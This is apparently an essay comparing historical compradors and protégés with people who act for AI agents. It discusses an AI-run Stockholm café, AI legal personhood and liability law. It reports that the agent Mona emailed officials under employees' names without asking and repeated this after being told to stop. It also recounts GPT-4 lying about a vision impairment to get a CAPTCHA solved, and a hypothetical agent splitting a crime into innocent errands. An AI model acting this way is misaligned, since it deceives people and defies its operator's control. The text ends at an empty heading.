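# Human intermediaries for AI systems: the comparison with compradors and protégés

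## What compradors and protégés did, and for what return

A comprador was a Chinese merchant or manager contracted to run a foreign firm's dealings with Chinese people, mainly in the ports China opened to foreign trade after 1842. A protégé was a local subject, in the Ottoman Empire or Morocco for example, whom a foreign consulate protected, exempting him from some local taxes and courts. Both earned their living as intermediaries between local people and foreigners who could not act freely in the country.

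Some writers on artificial intelligence expect AI systems to depend on humans in a similar way. An AI system cannot own property or make a contract in its own name, it has no body, and strangers have little reason to trust it. It may therefore have to act through people. Whether the history of compradors and protégés is a guide to how that would go depends on what these men did, what they got in return, and which circumstances made foreigners accept the terms.

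### Why foreign firms needed a local manager

Until 1842 foreign merchants could trade by sea at only one Chinese port, Canton (Guangzhou), and only through the Cohong, a guild of merchants the Qing government had appointed as exclusive brokers. The Treaty of Nanjing, which China signed after losing the First Opium War to Britain, ended that monopoly and opened more ports. Foreigners in these treaty ports lived under the law of their own consuls, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. *The changing nature of Sino-foreign business relationships, 1842-1941* (Cox and Chan, 2000) traces the word comprador, from the Portuguese for buyer, to the Chinese servants who had bought provisions for foreign merchants in Canton and Macao. When the trading houses set up offices in the new ports, each made a comprador its house steward, and his duties later expanded.

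The firms could do little in China without a comprador, because hardly any of their foreign staff spoke Chinese. Jernigan, an American lawyer in Shanghai, complained in *China in Law and Commerce* (1905) that the firms had never encouraged their employees to learn it, and that this ignorance gave the compradors great power. He was not a neutral witness, since he thought the system restricted trade. He blamed the state of business almost as much on the foreign managers' idleness as on the compradors' interests.

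Chinese trade used silver by weight, but the unit of weight, the tael, differed from city to city, and foreign silver dollars and copper coins also circulated. Firms employed a shroff, a specialist who collected accounts, followed local exchange rates and looked after loose cash. According to Jernigan, the foreign head of a firm also thought it beneath his dignity to handle cash. Credit was a harder problem, because a Chinese buyer of imported goods might pay with an order on a native bank, and the foreign seller had no good way to judge whether that bank was sound.

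Tea and silk, the main exports, came from the interior. *Compradors, Firm Architecture and the 'Reinvention' of British Trading Companies* (Cox, Huang and Metcalfe, 2003) describes how the treaty system limited how far foreigners could extend their business. A British merchant in Shanghai had the protection of his consul's court, but that court was of little use to him in a tea district several days' journey away.

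Even inside the ports, a foreign creditor who won his case might not recover his money. Motono (2020), in *The Import Sales Contract System in Shanghai 1903–1918*, studied commercial disputes in the archives of the American consulate-general. British creditors of the 1860s to 1880s who won a judgment at Shanghai's Mixed Court, which tried Chinese defendants in the foreign settlement, often found that the debtor had left the settlement with his property or had bargained the debt down. The problem persisted two decades later, when the American Trading Company won a claim for 92,181.69 taels against a Chinese firm of cotton dealers but collected only 6,000. All but one of the partners had fled after court runners took a large bribe and warned them that they would be arrested. These defendants were customers, not compradors, but such losses gave a foreign firm good reason to want a man on its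 own premises who would pay when a customer did not.

### The comprador's contract

Cox and Chan call Yen-p'ing Hao's *The Comprador in Nineteenth Century China* (1970) the most complete treatment of the subject in English. Hao worked mainly from the records of three large trading houses, Russell & Co., Augustine Heard & Co. and Jardine, Matheson & Co., and covered the period up to 1890. Cox and colleagues add the archive of another large house, John Swire & Sons, and the memoir of a man who worked in its comprador's office. Because this evidence comes mostly from large firms, it describes them better than small ones.

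Firms at first chose compradors on trust and reputation, but from the 1850s a new comprador usually needed a financial guarantee from an existing one, who promised to cover the firm's losses if the new man failed. Nearly every comprador also had to put up securities and a cash deposit. Wong Kong, comprador to Smith, Archer & Co. in Hong Kong, directed his trustees in his will to stand surety for up to 5,000 dollars for any son who became a comprador. While the surety ran, the trustees were to hold back an equal part of that son's inheritance and pay him only the income from it, so if he stole from his employer, the loss would have come out of his own inheritance.

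Guarantors tended to back men from their own home region, so compradors formed interlocking groups. Cantonese merchants, some with roots in the old Cohong trade, were the leading compradors until the 1870s, when men from Jiangsu and Zhejiang began to compete with them in Shanghai. In the early years of the treaty ports there were only about 250 compradors in all.

The contract gave the comprador a fixed salary and a commission. The salary matters for the comparison with protégés because, Cox and colleagues argue, compradors who dealt with Chinese merchants drew it largely to gain protection as employees of a foreigner, when in fact they were merchants doing business for foreign principals. Cox and Chan trace most of the later trouble to this mixture of roles. The firm paid for the comprador's knowledge of Chinese commercial networks and his access to them, and he could use neither without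 more freedom of action than an ordinary employee had.

The comprador's most basic duties in the trading house were to buy daily necessities and to hire, supervise and vouch for the Chinese staff, from the shroffs to the cooks. His office was in the firm's building, but the staff took orders from him, not from the foreign partners. Historians, following Hao, describe this arrangement as a firm within a firm. He recruited largely through kin and people from his home district, which also made it easier to pass his post to a relative.

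As treasurer, the comprador also received and kept the firm's coin, bullion, native bank bills, cheques and drafts, and exchanged one kind of money for another. He interpreted, found customers, gathered market news and dealt with Chinese officials, many of whom he knew well. His value to the firm rose with his political influence and social standing. Jernigan, despite his hostility, called him a walking encyclopaedia who knew something about every large merchant in the interior or could find it out at short notice. According to Jernigan, he often saved his employer from deals with smooth-tongued men whose solvency was doubtful.

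Buying took the comprador or his agents out of the port. A house with enough capital, such as Jardine, Matheson, would give a trusted Chinese agent a large sum in silver, or a stock of opium, and send him upcountry to buy tea and silk directly from suppliers. He negotiated with native merchants in the firm's name, without supervision from the firm. Sometimes the comprador instead signed a contract as an independent merchant to deliver produce to his own employer. Over the years, these upcountry buyers moved into grading, sorting and the first stages of processing.

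A comprador's job could grow to cover several lines of business, as it did at Butterfield & Swire, the agent of John Swire & Sons in the Far East. Its first Shanghai comprador, Cheng Kuanying, described his work as winning shipping business, running the warehouse, and loading and unloading cargo. When the company went into sugar in 1881 and dockyards in 1908, it also put the chief comprador in charge of selling sugar and of hiring and supervising dockyard workers. It later appointed separate compradors for particular lines, and in the 1920s it brought in a new man for insurance because London thought the existing Shanghai comprador useless at it. The chief posts rarely changed hands, and over its entire history the company had five general compradors in Shanghai and three in Hong Kong.

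The comprador's heaviest duty was to guarantee other people's payments. When a Chinese firm bought imported goods with an order on a native bank, he guaranteed payment to the foreign seller. From the 1870s, foreign banks such as the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank made short-term loans, known as chop loans, to small Chinese banks, and a comprador guaranteed these too. He pledged his own money for the solvency of people the foreigners did not know, while another man had pledged money for his honesty. For the firm, a promise from someone on its premises, with a deposit in its safe, was worth more than a court judgment against a merchant who could leave town.

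Foreign firms could also be liable for their compradors' dealings. Chinese businesses used a chop, or carved seal, in place of a signature, and a foreign firm's comprador held chops bearing the firm's Chinese name. Jernigan gives the leading case, which the British Supreme Court heard in November 1884 on appeal from Tientsin. A Chinese house had sold gold to the comprador of David Sassoon, Sons & Company, and he had stamped the receipts with Sassoon's chop. Sassoon argued that the purchase was the comprador's private business and that it had never authorised the use of its seal. One assessor at the original trial recorded that he had never heard of a comprador in foreign employment who kept a separate seal, even for his own business. The judge, Sir Richard Rennie, held that a chop which a principal allows its comprador to use is as good as a signature, and Sassoon was therefore liable to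 the sellers.

Motono found that the same outcome was typical when British firms bought Chinese goods from the 1860s to the early 1880s. Vendors sold to the comprador on credit, relied on the British firm's capital as security, and usually recovered the full debt from the firm when he failed to pay. The comprador guaranteed customers' debts to the firm, but the firm also ended up guaranteeing the comprador's debts, without quite intending to.

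Firms tried to limit the danger by forbidding the comprador to trade for himself. Swire's contracts typically stated that he "shall devote all his entire time and continuous attention to their business" and required written consent for any other pursuit or speculation. Firms seldom managed to enforce this, because nobody inside the firm could supervise an office that worked in a language the partners did not read. The ban also conflicted with the reason for hiring him, since, as Cox and Chan point out, the most productive compradors tended to have established businesses and connections of their own.

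Swire's sugar business in Hong Kong is the best-documented example. Mok Ying Kui, an assistant comprador whose father and brother both held the chief post there, described in a memoir how the office made its money. Commission was a small part of its income. Most came from what foreigners called squeeze, the unofficial cut that a go-between kept. When the market boomed, the office bought sugar from Swire's refinery under the names of various companies and resold it at a much higher price. When the market was slack, it acted as an agent again and took its commission.

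The father, Mok Chou Cheung, had his own firm in Canton with a special sugar warehouse. The firm bought sugar from December to March, when the native factories were producing and prices were low, and held it until demand for mooncakes pushed prices up towards June. A single transaction could bring in tens of thousands of Hong Kong dollars, against a normal profit of several thousand a month. These amounts are hard to check because they come from a family account, and the company's archive has few records of the dealings. The later settlement is stronger evidence that something was wrong. Swire claimed that the brother, Mok Kan Sang, had cost it HK$800,000 by buying sugar bags above the market price between 1920 and 1925, and he paid HK$250,000 in compensation in 1929.

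Successful compradors could easily leave their employers. Many did so once they had enough capital, and went on serving the same houses as independent commission agents, with their upcountry contacts intact. Jernigan wrote that the comprador had always been the firm's servant forty years earlier, but by 1905 was its master and could in many cases have bought it out. Jernigan was writing as a polemicist, but Cox and Chan reach a similar view from better evidence: the comprador, not his employer, held the pivotal position because he controlled vital information, and foreign firms had largely given up the system by the 1930s.

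### Protégé status

A comprador held a contract with a firm, while a protégé held a document from a state. The protégé's main benefit was relief from another state's demands.

In the Ottoman Empire the arrangement grew out of the capitulations, grants by which the sultans, mostly from the sixteenth century on, gave privileges to subjects of Christian powers living or trading in Ottoman lands. A foreign trader under a capitulation was exempt from local prosecution, taxes and conscription, and officials could not search his home. Embassies and consulates recruited interpreters, called dragomans, from among the sultan's non-Muslim subjects, and these interpreters came to share in the privileges. An interpreter proved his status with a berat, a decree in the sultan's name that the Ottoman government issued at the embassy's request.

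Berats came to be worth more than the interpreting, and embassies began to sell them to merchants who translated nothing. These merchants were called honorary dragomans. A Greek or Armenian merchant in an eighteenth-century Ottoman port who bought a berat escaped taxes that his competitors had to pay, and he could bring his commercial affairs under European law. Berat holders became an influential group in the empire's trade with Europe. The sultan kept some control over them, since every berat had to be renewed when a new ruler came to the throne.

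In Morocco the typical protégé of the late nineteenth century did actual work for foreigners. He might work for a consul or vice-consul, or as a local broker for a European trading house, buying wool or hides in the interior, where the house's own staff could not easily go. Protection exempted him from taxes to the Makhzen, the sultan's government, and sheltered him from courts that could be arbitrary. A local official who wanted to arrest him had to deal with the consul first. At first only Moroccans, Muslim and Jewish, could hold the status, but by the 1860s consulates were granting it to Europeans as well.

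The sultan lost a taxpayer and part of his authority over a subject with each grant of protection. Hassan I complained that the foreign powers, especially France and Spain, abused the system, and a conference met in Madrid in 1880 at his request to restrain it. The resulting treaty regulated protection but still let foreign officials employ local people, so it also strengthened the practice's basis in international law.

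A principal is the party on whose behalf someone acts. A patron is a principal that also protects the person who acts for it. A trading house was its comprador's principal, and it became something of a patron when he took its salary for the protection. The consul in Morocco was a patron in the full sense. The definition fits the honorary dragoman's embassy less well, because he did little for it beyond paying it.

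| | Service supplied | Return received | Who could punish him | How he could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprador | Ran the Chinese staff, kept the silver, bought and sold for the firm, guaranteed customers' debts | Salary, commission, profits from his own trade, some protection as a foreigner's employee | The firm, through dismissal, his deposit or a lawsuit; Chinese officials and courts | Resign and carry on as an independent commission agent |
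| Protégé | Interpreting, brokerage or other work for a consulate or foreign merchant; in the Ottoman case often only a payment | Exemption from some local taxes; access to European law or shelter from local courts | The consul, who could withdraw protection; local officials only with difficulty | Give up the paper and fall back under local taxes and courts |

The largest difference between the two is in the last column. A successful comprador kept his capital and contacts when he resigned, while a protégé's advantage lasted only as long as his patron's protection. The protégé therefore had far more to lose from a quarrel.

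### From treaty ports to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, making payments or booking services. Its operator is the company or person that runs it and is legally responsible for it. A human intermediary is a person who deals with other people or offices, or acts in the physical world, on behalf of an AI system.

A trading house gave its comprador his orders and also answered for him in court, as Sassoon learned. With an AI agent those two roles can be separate, which complicates the comparison. The human's instructions may come from software, while the liability stays with a company that may never have heard of him.

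A resemblance between the two situations matters only if the mechanism that produced the historical result is also present in the AI case. Foreign firms relied on compradors partly because their staff could not read Chinese. Current AI systems read and write Chinese and most other widely spoken languages, so they do not need human intermediaries for that reason. The barrier around the treaty ports is a more promising comparison, because it held back foreigners however well they spoke Chinese. The lack of legal personhood (the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name) likewise holds back AI systems however capable they are.

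Cox and colleagues report that embezzlement and squeeze were less frequent in shipping, insurance and banking than in the produce trade. Their explanation is that a comprador who handled goods could also deal in them on his own account. The wording of the contract or the character of the man cannot easily explain the difference, since at Swire one chief comprador ran both shipping and sugar. If they are right, a person who buys stock for an AI-run shop has a good deal of the comprador's opportunity for embezzlement and squeeze, while a person who photographs a shop front for an AI agent has little.

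## Lending legal standing to an AI system

A legal person does not have to be human. Companies and universities have legal personhood, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament gave it to the Whanganui River. AI systems lack it because no legislature has given it to them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the same gap in criminal law, where an AI system is software or property, with no capacity to act and no mind that could form a guilty intention.

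Legal personhood would not entirely remove an AI system's need for human representatives. New Zealand's Whanganui River, which is a legal person, acts through two people, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the river's Māori tribes. An AI system could write its own letters and instruct its own lawyers, so it would depend on its representatives much less than a river does.

### What a café needs from a legal person

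Even a small café needs a legal person behind it for several purposes. The landlord wants a tenant who owes the rent for the whole term. A bank that opens an account for a company has to find out which human beings own or control the company. The authorities issue food and alcohol permits to a holder they can inspect, fine or close down. Somebody must employ the staff, withhold their tax and answer for accidents, and a customer who falls ill from the food needs someone to sue.

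Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, studies AI agents by giving them real businesses and money to manage. It began with a vending machine in the office of the AI company Anthropic and moved on to stores and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Its Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026. People make and serve the coffee, while an agent named Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini model, manages nearly everything else. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Andon Labs staff told Mona to try to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them.

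Andon Labs signed the lease for a space at Norrbackagatan 48 and then gave the space to Mona, its AI agent. This account comes from the company's own post about the experiment, which lukaspetersson quotes in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Mona signed the lease itself. The company's account is more reliable, and a lease signed only by Mona would have had no legal tenant.

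Once it had the lease, Mona did much of a human manager's work. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent analysed the document and listed urgent tasks, including the food business registration, the landlord's approvals and the deadline for a 13,000-dollar deposit. It advertised for staff, rejected applicants it judged underqualified for speciality coffee, and hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack. Andon Labs is their legal employer and owes them their wages.

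Mona's lack of legal personhood was unusually visible in Sweden, where people identify themselves to banks, authorities and many businesses with BankID. Banks issue this electronic ID to individuals, and it requires a personal identity number. Mona could not get a BankID, so it chose suppliers that would deal with it without one, ynet reports, drawing on the Swedish press. It took a three-year fixed electricity contract from Vattenfall because the company allowed signing without BankID, and it arranged fibre internet with Bahnhof by email.

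These workarounds had drawbacks. A three-year contract is a long commitment for an experiment with no announced end date, and ease of signing had counted for more than anything a wider search might have found. Whenever BankID was required, an employee had to identify himself. The banks' terms forbid a holder to let anyone else use his BankID, so an employee who follows them cannot give it to an agent permanently, the way a trading house gave its carved seal to the comprador. He has to be there for each signature, which gives him a chance to read what he is signing.

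Public offices varied in what they required. The Swedish police handle permits for outdoor seating, and their online service did not require BankID, so Mona applied by itself. It attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision before granting the permit. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, objected that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part. He wants a human to approve any outbound action that affects others. A BankID requirement would have had roughly that effect, since an employee would have had to look at the sketch, or at least submit it under their own name.

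The agent, Mona, went further with the alcohol licensing department. It sent emails in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Mona had no name of its own that officials would take seriously, and it used the employees' names without asking them.

In the case of Sassoon's chop, a British court held a trading house to receipts that its comprador had stamped with the firm's seal. Andon Labs is in roughly Sassoon's position, because it had let the agent write to outsiders on its behalf. The case therefore suggests that the company would find it hard to disown the emails. The employees had not allowed the agent to act for them, so a court would have little reason to hold them to a promise made in their names, though they would still have to explain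 themselves to the licensing department.

### Who answers for the orders

Mona made many bad purchases. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and, when the baristas objected, suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. According to PYMNTS, it missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, and it sent a supplier of disposables ten separate orders within 48 hours. Such purchases raise the legal question of who owes the money for orders that no human placed or would have placed.

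The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no human knew the terms. It defines these agents as programs that start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each step. In their commentary, the drafters treated the program as a tool and the person who uses it as responsible for the results. They added that programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

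The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. Only a person can be a principal or an agent in the legal sense, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way the user did not expect. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger damages.

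None of this binds a Swedish court, though the suppliers in Stockholm acted much as if it did. They delivered the eggs and napkins and were paid from the café's stake. A buyer might escape such a contract under the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 and which has no force until a legislature enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, but it includes an optional exception for actions that the person could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. An egg wholesaler has no way of knowing that a café lacks a stove, so the egg sale would stand. But a supplier who receives ten orders from one small café in two days might be expected to call and check.

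The café's results show why suppliers need someone to claim against. It took in 44,000 kronor, a little over 4,000 dollars, in its first two weeks. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that during a visit in June, a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor left of a 300,000-kronor stake. By then Andon Labs had moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which tracked spending more closely. ynet reports that under Gemini the café spent about 38,000 dollars and took in 9,000. The café still did poorly after the change of model. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

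Andon Labs does not regard the café as a commercial venture and can absorb the loss. An agent with only the café's revenue would have left its landlord, wholesaler and baristas unpaid. A human manager who ran up such debts through a company might also leave the creditors unpaid, but they would know whom to ask for the company's accounts.

Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, raised a harder case with reporters, asking who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning. European food law gives a formal answer for the café as it stands. It places the duty on the "food business operator", defined as the natural or legal person in control of the business, which cannot be Mona. Karakaya worries more broadly that mistakes will harm people if the organisation around the agent is too thin to catch them, and establishing who is liable does not prevent that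 harm.

An intermediary who works for an agent with an operator is therefore fairly safe from personal liability on contracts. A barista who accepts a delivery at Andon Café does so for Andon Labs, and the company owes the debt. He would be in a much worse position if the agent had no operator, for instance because nobody admitted to renting the server it ran on. Under the *Restatement*, someone who knowingly makes a contract for a principal that does not exist or cannot make contracts becomes a party to it unless the other side agrees otherwise. English judges reached a similar result in *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), where the promoters of a hotel ordered wine for a company they had not yet formed and had to pay for it themselves. A person who signed a lease "for" an AI system with no operator would likewise be the tenant, and would owe the rent if the system stopped sending money.

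### A company with nobody in it

An AI system might use a company's legal standing instead of borrowing a human's. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law on limited liability companies already allows something close to this. A human founds a company as its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the document that governs how the company runs, which requires the company to do whatever a specified AI system decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving a legal person that has no members and follows the system's decisions.

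The obvious obstacle is that many state statutes dissolve a company after a period without members, which is 90 days in the uniform act on which a number of states base their law. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the founder can remove in the operating agreement before he leaves, because the act lists the matters that such an agreement may not change and this ground for dissolution is not among them. Nobody would have to grant the AI system personhood, because the company would be the legal person. The company's papers would mention the system only as the way the company makes decisions.

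Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The wording of the uniform act gives the sceptics some support, since it defines an operating agreement as the agreement of the members, and it is unclear what that means when a company has no members. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted that companies without human controllers were possible but thought them dangerous, especially in the hands of criminals. He doubted that the states would close the gap, because they compete for company registrations. Bayern seems to be right on the narrow textual point about default rules, but a judge would have several respectable grounds for dissolving a company that belonged to nobody, and the argument will remain uncertain until a judge has to decide.

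Even if Bayern is right, the company would still need people. Every American state requires a company to keep a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address who accepts legal papers for it. Under a federal rule in force since 2018, a bank that takes on a company as a customer must identify a person with significant responsibility for controlling it. A memberless company would have nobody to name unless someone agreed to be named, and that person would be in much the same position as one who signed the lease.

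The scheme is also hard to use elsewhere. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and Swedish law does not allow one company to sit on another's board, so Andon Labs could not have turned Mona's café into a Swedish company and left it with no human on its board. Wyoming has the most accommodating law. Since 2021 it has allowed members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs its affairs through software on a blockchain, to register it as a limited liability company and leave its management to the software. The law was written for human investors, and it still requires a registered agent in the state.

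### Laws that rule personhood out

Legislators have mostly moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. All three laws list AI alongside animals or parts of nature, which suggests that their sponsors were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as about AI.

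Ohio's House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but in 2020 it resolved that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

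A statute like Utah's would not have prevented anything that happened at Andon Café, because Andon Labs never asked anyone to recognise Mona as a person. It probably does not apply to Bayern's company either, since the state would only be recognising a company. The Ohio bill would go further by banning AI managers, though a human who held the title and signed whatever the system proposed might satisfy its wording. Such a law would make that human more valuable, much as the treaty limits on foreigners in China made Chinese agents more valuable. The less a foreign firm could do for itself inland, the more it had to pay a Chinese agent to act for it.

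### When the errand is part of a crime

A person who signs a lease for an AI agent knows what he is signing, but someone who runs a single errand for one may know much less, and the errand may be part of a crime. Krook considers an agent with a payment card and an account on a freelance site. It can divide a plan into small jobs, each of them legal, such as renting storage space or buying tickets to a sporting event, and give each job to a different person. Krook calls these people taskers.

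English law treats someone who unknowingly carries out another's crime as an innocent agent. Krook's main example is the Elizabethan case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder because the law treated him as having committed the act through his wife, who was guilty of nothing. A tasker's liability likewise depends on what he knew or intended, even though nobody can prosecute the AI system that gave him the job.

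The doctrine works well when a guilty human is behind the agent's request. If a user asks an agent to help him rob a bank, and the agent hires a man to rent a van, the user is liable, and his chat logs could serve as evidence against him. The man is not liable unless he knew about the plan. Krook adds that a tasker who suspects something and deliberately doesn't ask may also have a guilty mind.

Responsibility is difficult to assign when no human at the top is guilty. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make him a lot of money and finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with hired people establishing the company and running the meetings. The user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, the AI system cannot be guilty, and the hired people may have thought they were doing ordinary office work. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas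 Matthias.

Part of Krook's account of the law is out of date, which matters for anyone who works for an AI agent. He relies on a 1985 Privy Council decision, under which a user is liable for a further crime if he foresaw it as a possible result of the joint plan. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. This makes it harder to convict a user whose agent went beyond his instructions, so the gap in the user's liability is somewhat wider than Krook's account implies.

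His other leading case, *Cogan and Leak* (1976), concerns a husband who deceived a friend into believing that his wife consented to sex with the friend. A jury convicted the friend, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because he might honestly have believed that she consented. Krook writes, incorrectly, that the friend faced no charge. Since 2003 English law has required such a belief to be reasonable as well. How far a mistake protects someone therefore depends on the offence, and a tasker cannot assume that honest ignorance will always be enough.

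Handling money is the clearest danger for an intermediary. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a person in Britain commits an offence by joining an arrangement that they know or suspect will help someone else keep or use criminal property. Someone who receives payments for an AI agent and passes them on, as a comprador did with his firm's silver, can be guilty if they suspect the money is criminal, even if they know of no particular crime.

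Civil law is stricter still. In *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), cotton brokers bought cotton in good faith from a swindler and passed it on to a customer, earning only their commission. The House of Lords held them liable to the original owner for the cotton's value. An intermediary who collects and delivers goods at an AI agent's request runs a similar risk, whatever he believes about the goods.

The liability gap at the top is narrower for wrongs that do not require intent. A user who gives an agent a bank card and a vague order, then leaves it alone for weeks, may be reckless or negligent, and a victim who sues him for compensation does not have to prove that he intended the harm. Krook's argument is strongest for offences that require intent or dishonesty, including many serious ones.

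His remedy is to hold users and taskers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge, and to create offences of intent for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability is reasonable for users, who can set limits on the agent and read its records, but much harder to defend for taskers. The plan works by keeping each tasker from seeing the whole, so strict liability would punish them for not knowing what the agent hid. The argument for it is that the tasker is often the only participant the police can easily find, and that the threat of liability would make people ask questions before taking odd jobs. A rule based on suspicion, such as the one for criminal property, gives people nearly the same reason to ask and spares those who had no cause for suspicion.

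### The exchange runs the other way

The protégé was a local man who borrowed legal standing from a foreign state, and a consul could ruin him by withdrawing a document. At Andon Café the dependence is reversed, because the AI system borrows its standing from humans. Andon Labs can end Mona's business by giving up the lease, and a private person who fronted for an agent could halt its work by refusing to sign the next document.

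Missionary land purchases in nineteenth-century China are a closer precedent than the consulates. Protestant missionaries had no clear treaty right to buy land in the interior, so some bought it in the name of a Chinese convert. The convert lent the missionary his legal capacity to own property, as a human intermediary does for an AI system. He also bore the local risk, because officials who resented the mission could pressure him more easily than they could a foreigner with a consul.

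Land registration in Shanghai was a simple case of lending legal standing, though there the foreigner was the lender. Foreigners in the settlement held land under deeds that their consulates registered, and buyers and banks trusted these more than Chinese deeds. Many Chinese owners therefore paid a foreigner to register their land in his name. The foreigner supplied only his name, and signed a declaration of trust acknowledging the real owner. The owner kept the land and its income, and could sue in the foreigner's consular court if he tried to keep the property.

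The California case is closer to that of an AI system because the law barred the real buyer from owning the land at all. The state's Alien Land Law of 1913 prohibited immigrants who could not become citizens, chiefly the Japanese, from owning farmland. Kajiro Oyama bought land near San Diego in the 1930s in the name of his son Fred, an American by birth. California tried to confiscate it in 1944, but the Supreme Court ruled for the family in 1948 on the ground that the state had discriminated against Fred because of his parents' origin. A farmer in Oyama's position could hardly ask a court to enforce a private understanding that evaded the law, so it made sense to put the land in a relative's name.

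| Arrangement | Who lent standing | Who used it | What the user could do if the lender turned against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan protégé | The consulate | A local subject | Very little; he came back under the sultan's officials |
| Land in Shanghai | The foreigner named on the deed | The Chinese owner | Sue on the declaration of trust |
| Farmland in California | An American-born child or a friend | A Japanese immigrant | Rely on loyalty |
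| Andon Café | Andon Labs | Mona | Nothing; the company also controls the agent |
| An AI agent with no operator | The human who signs | The AI system | Stop paying |

The last row is hypothetical, and both sides in it are badly exposed. An AI system cannot bring a lawsuit or be the beneficiary of a trust, so a nominee who kept the café and its takings would face no legal claim. The nominee would personally owe the landlord and the suppliers and could not sue the system for what it had promised him, so a careful nominee would ask for the money in advance.

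## Doing physical work for an AI system

Errands are the simplest work people do for AI systems. Software can find a stranger in another city, write to him in his own language and send him money, but it cannot pick up a parcel. A person who photographs a shop front for an AI agent gives up an hour and takes on little risk, whereas a person who signs a lease for one may owe rent for years.

In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In one test it had the model, with researchers' help, ask a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment.

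Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that AI agents can hire people on RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched in February 2026. TaskRabbit's customers, by contrast, are human. RentAHuman has nearly the whole market for sites of its kind. An MIT researcher who searched two rival sites in May 2026 found one listing on one and none on the other.

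### How an agent hires someone

People who want work fill in a profile with their skills, location and rates. An agent reaches the profiles through an API, an interface that lets one program give instructions to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. According to Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, a connected agent can search for workers by skill, place and rate, and book one directly. It can also post a listing, which the site calls a bounty, with a description, a price and the number of workers wanted, and wait for people to apply.

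RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, describes the remaining steps. The client states in advance what proof of completion he wants, and he or his agent picks a worker. The worker does the job and sends the proof, often a photograph or a written confirmation. Once the client has compared the proof with the task and approved it, the site releases the payment, which it has held in escrow until then.

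It is less clear who approves the payment. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) describes a system that pays automatically once the worker shows that the job is done. However, Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, notes that the site's documentation also provides for a person to supervise and approve payments. An operator can presumably leave the whole purchase to the agent or approve the payment personally, and the worker cannot reliably tell which has happened.

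Most of the jobs are small. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports that someone in Porto earned nine euros for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, with no reason given. In Budapest, someone earned 70 dollars for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The sign was largely untrue, because Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, had come up with the job and offered the money himself.

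Other errands the press found in the first weeks included collecting parcels, attending events, installing hardware and signing documents. Signing differs from the others because a signature can bind the signer long after the errand is over.

### Who is behind the listings

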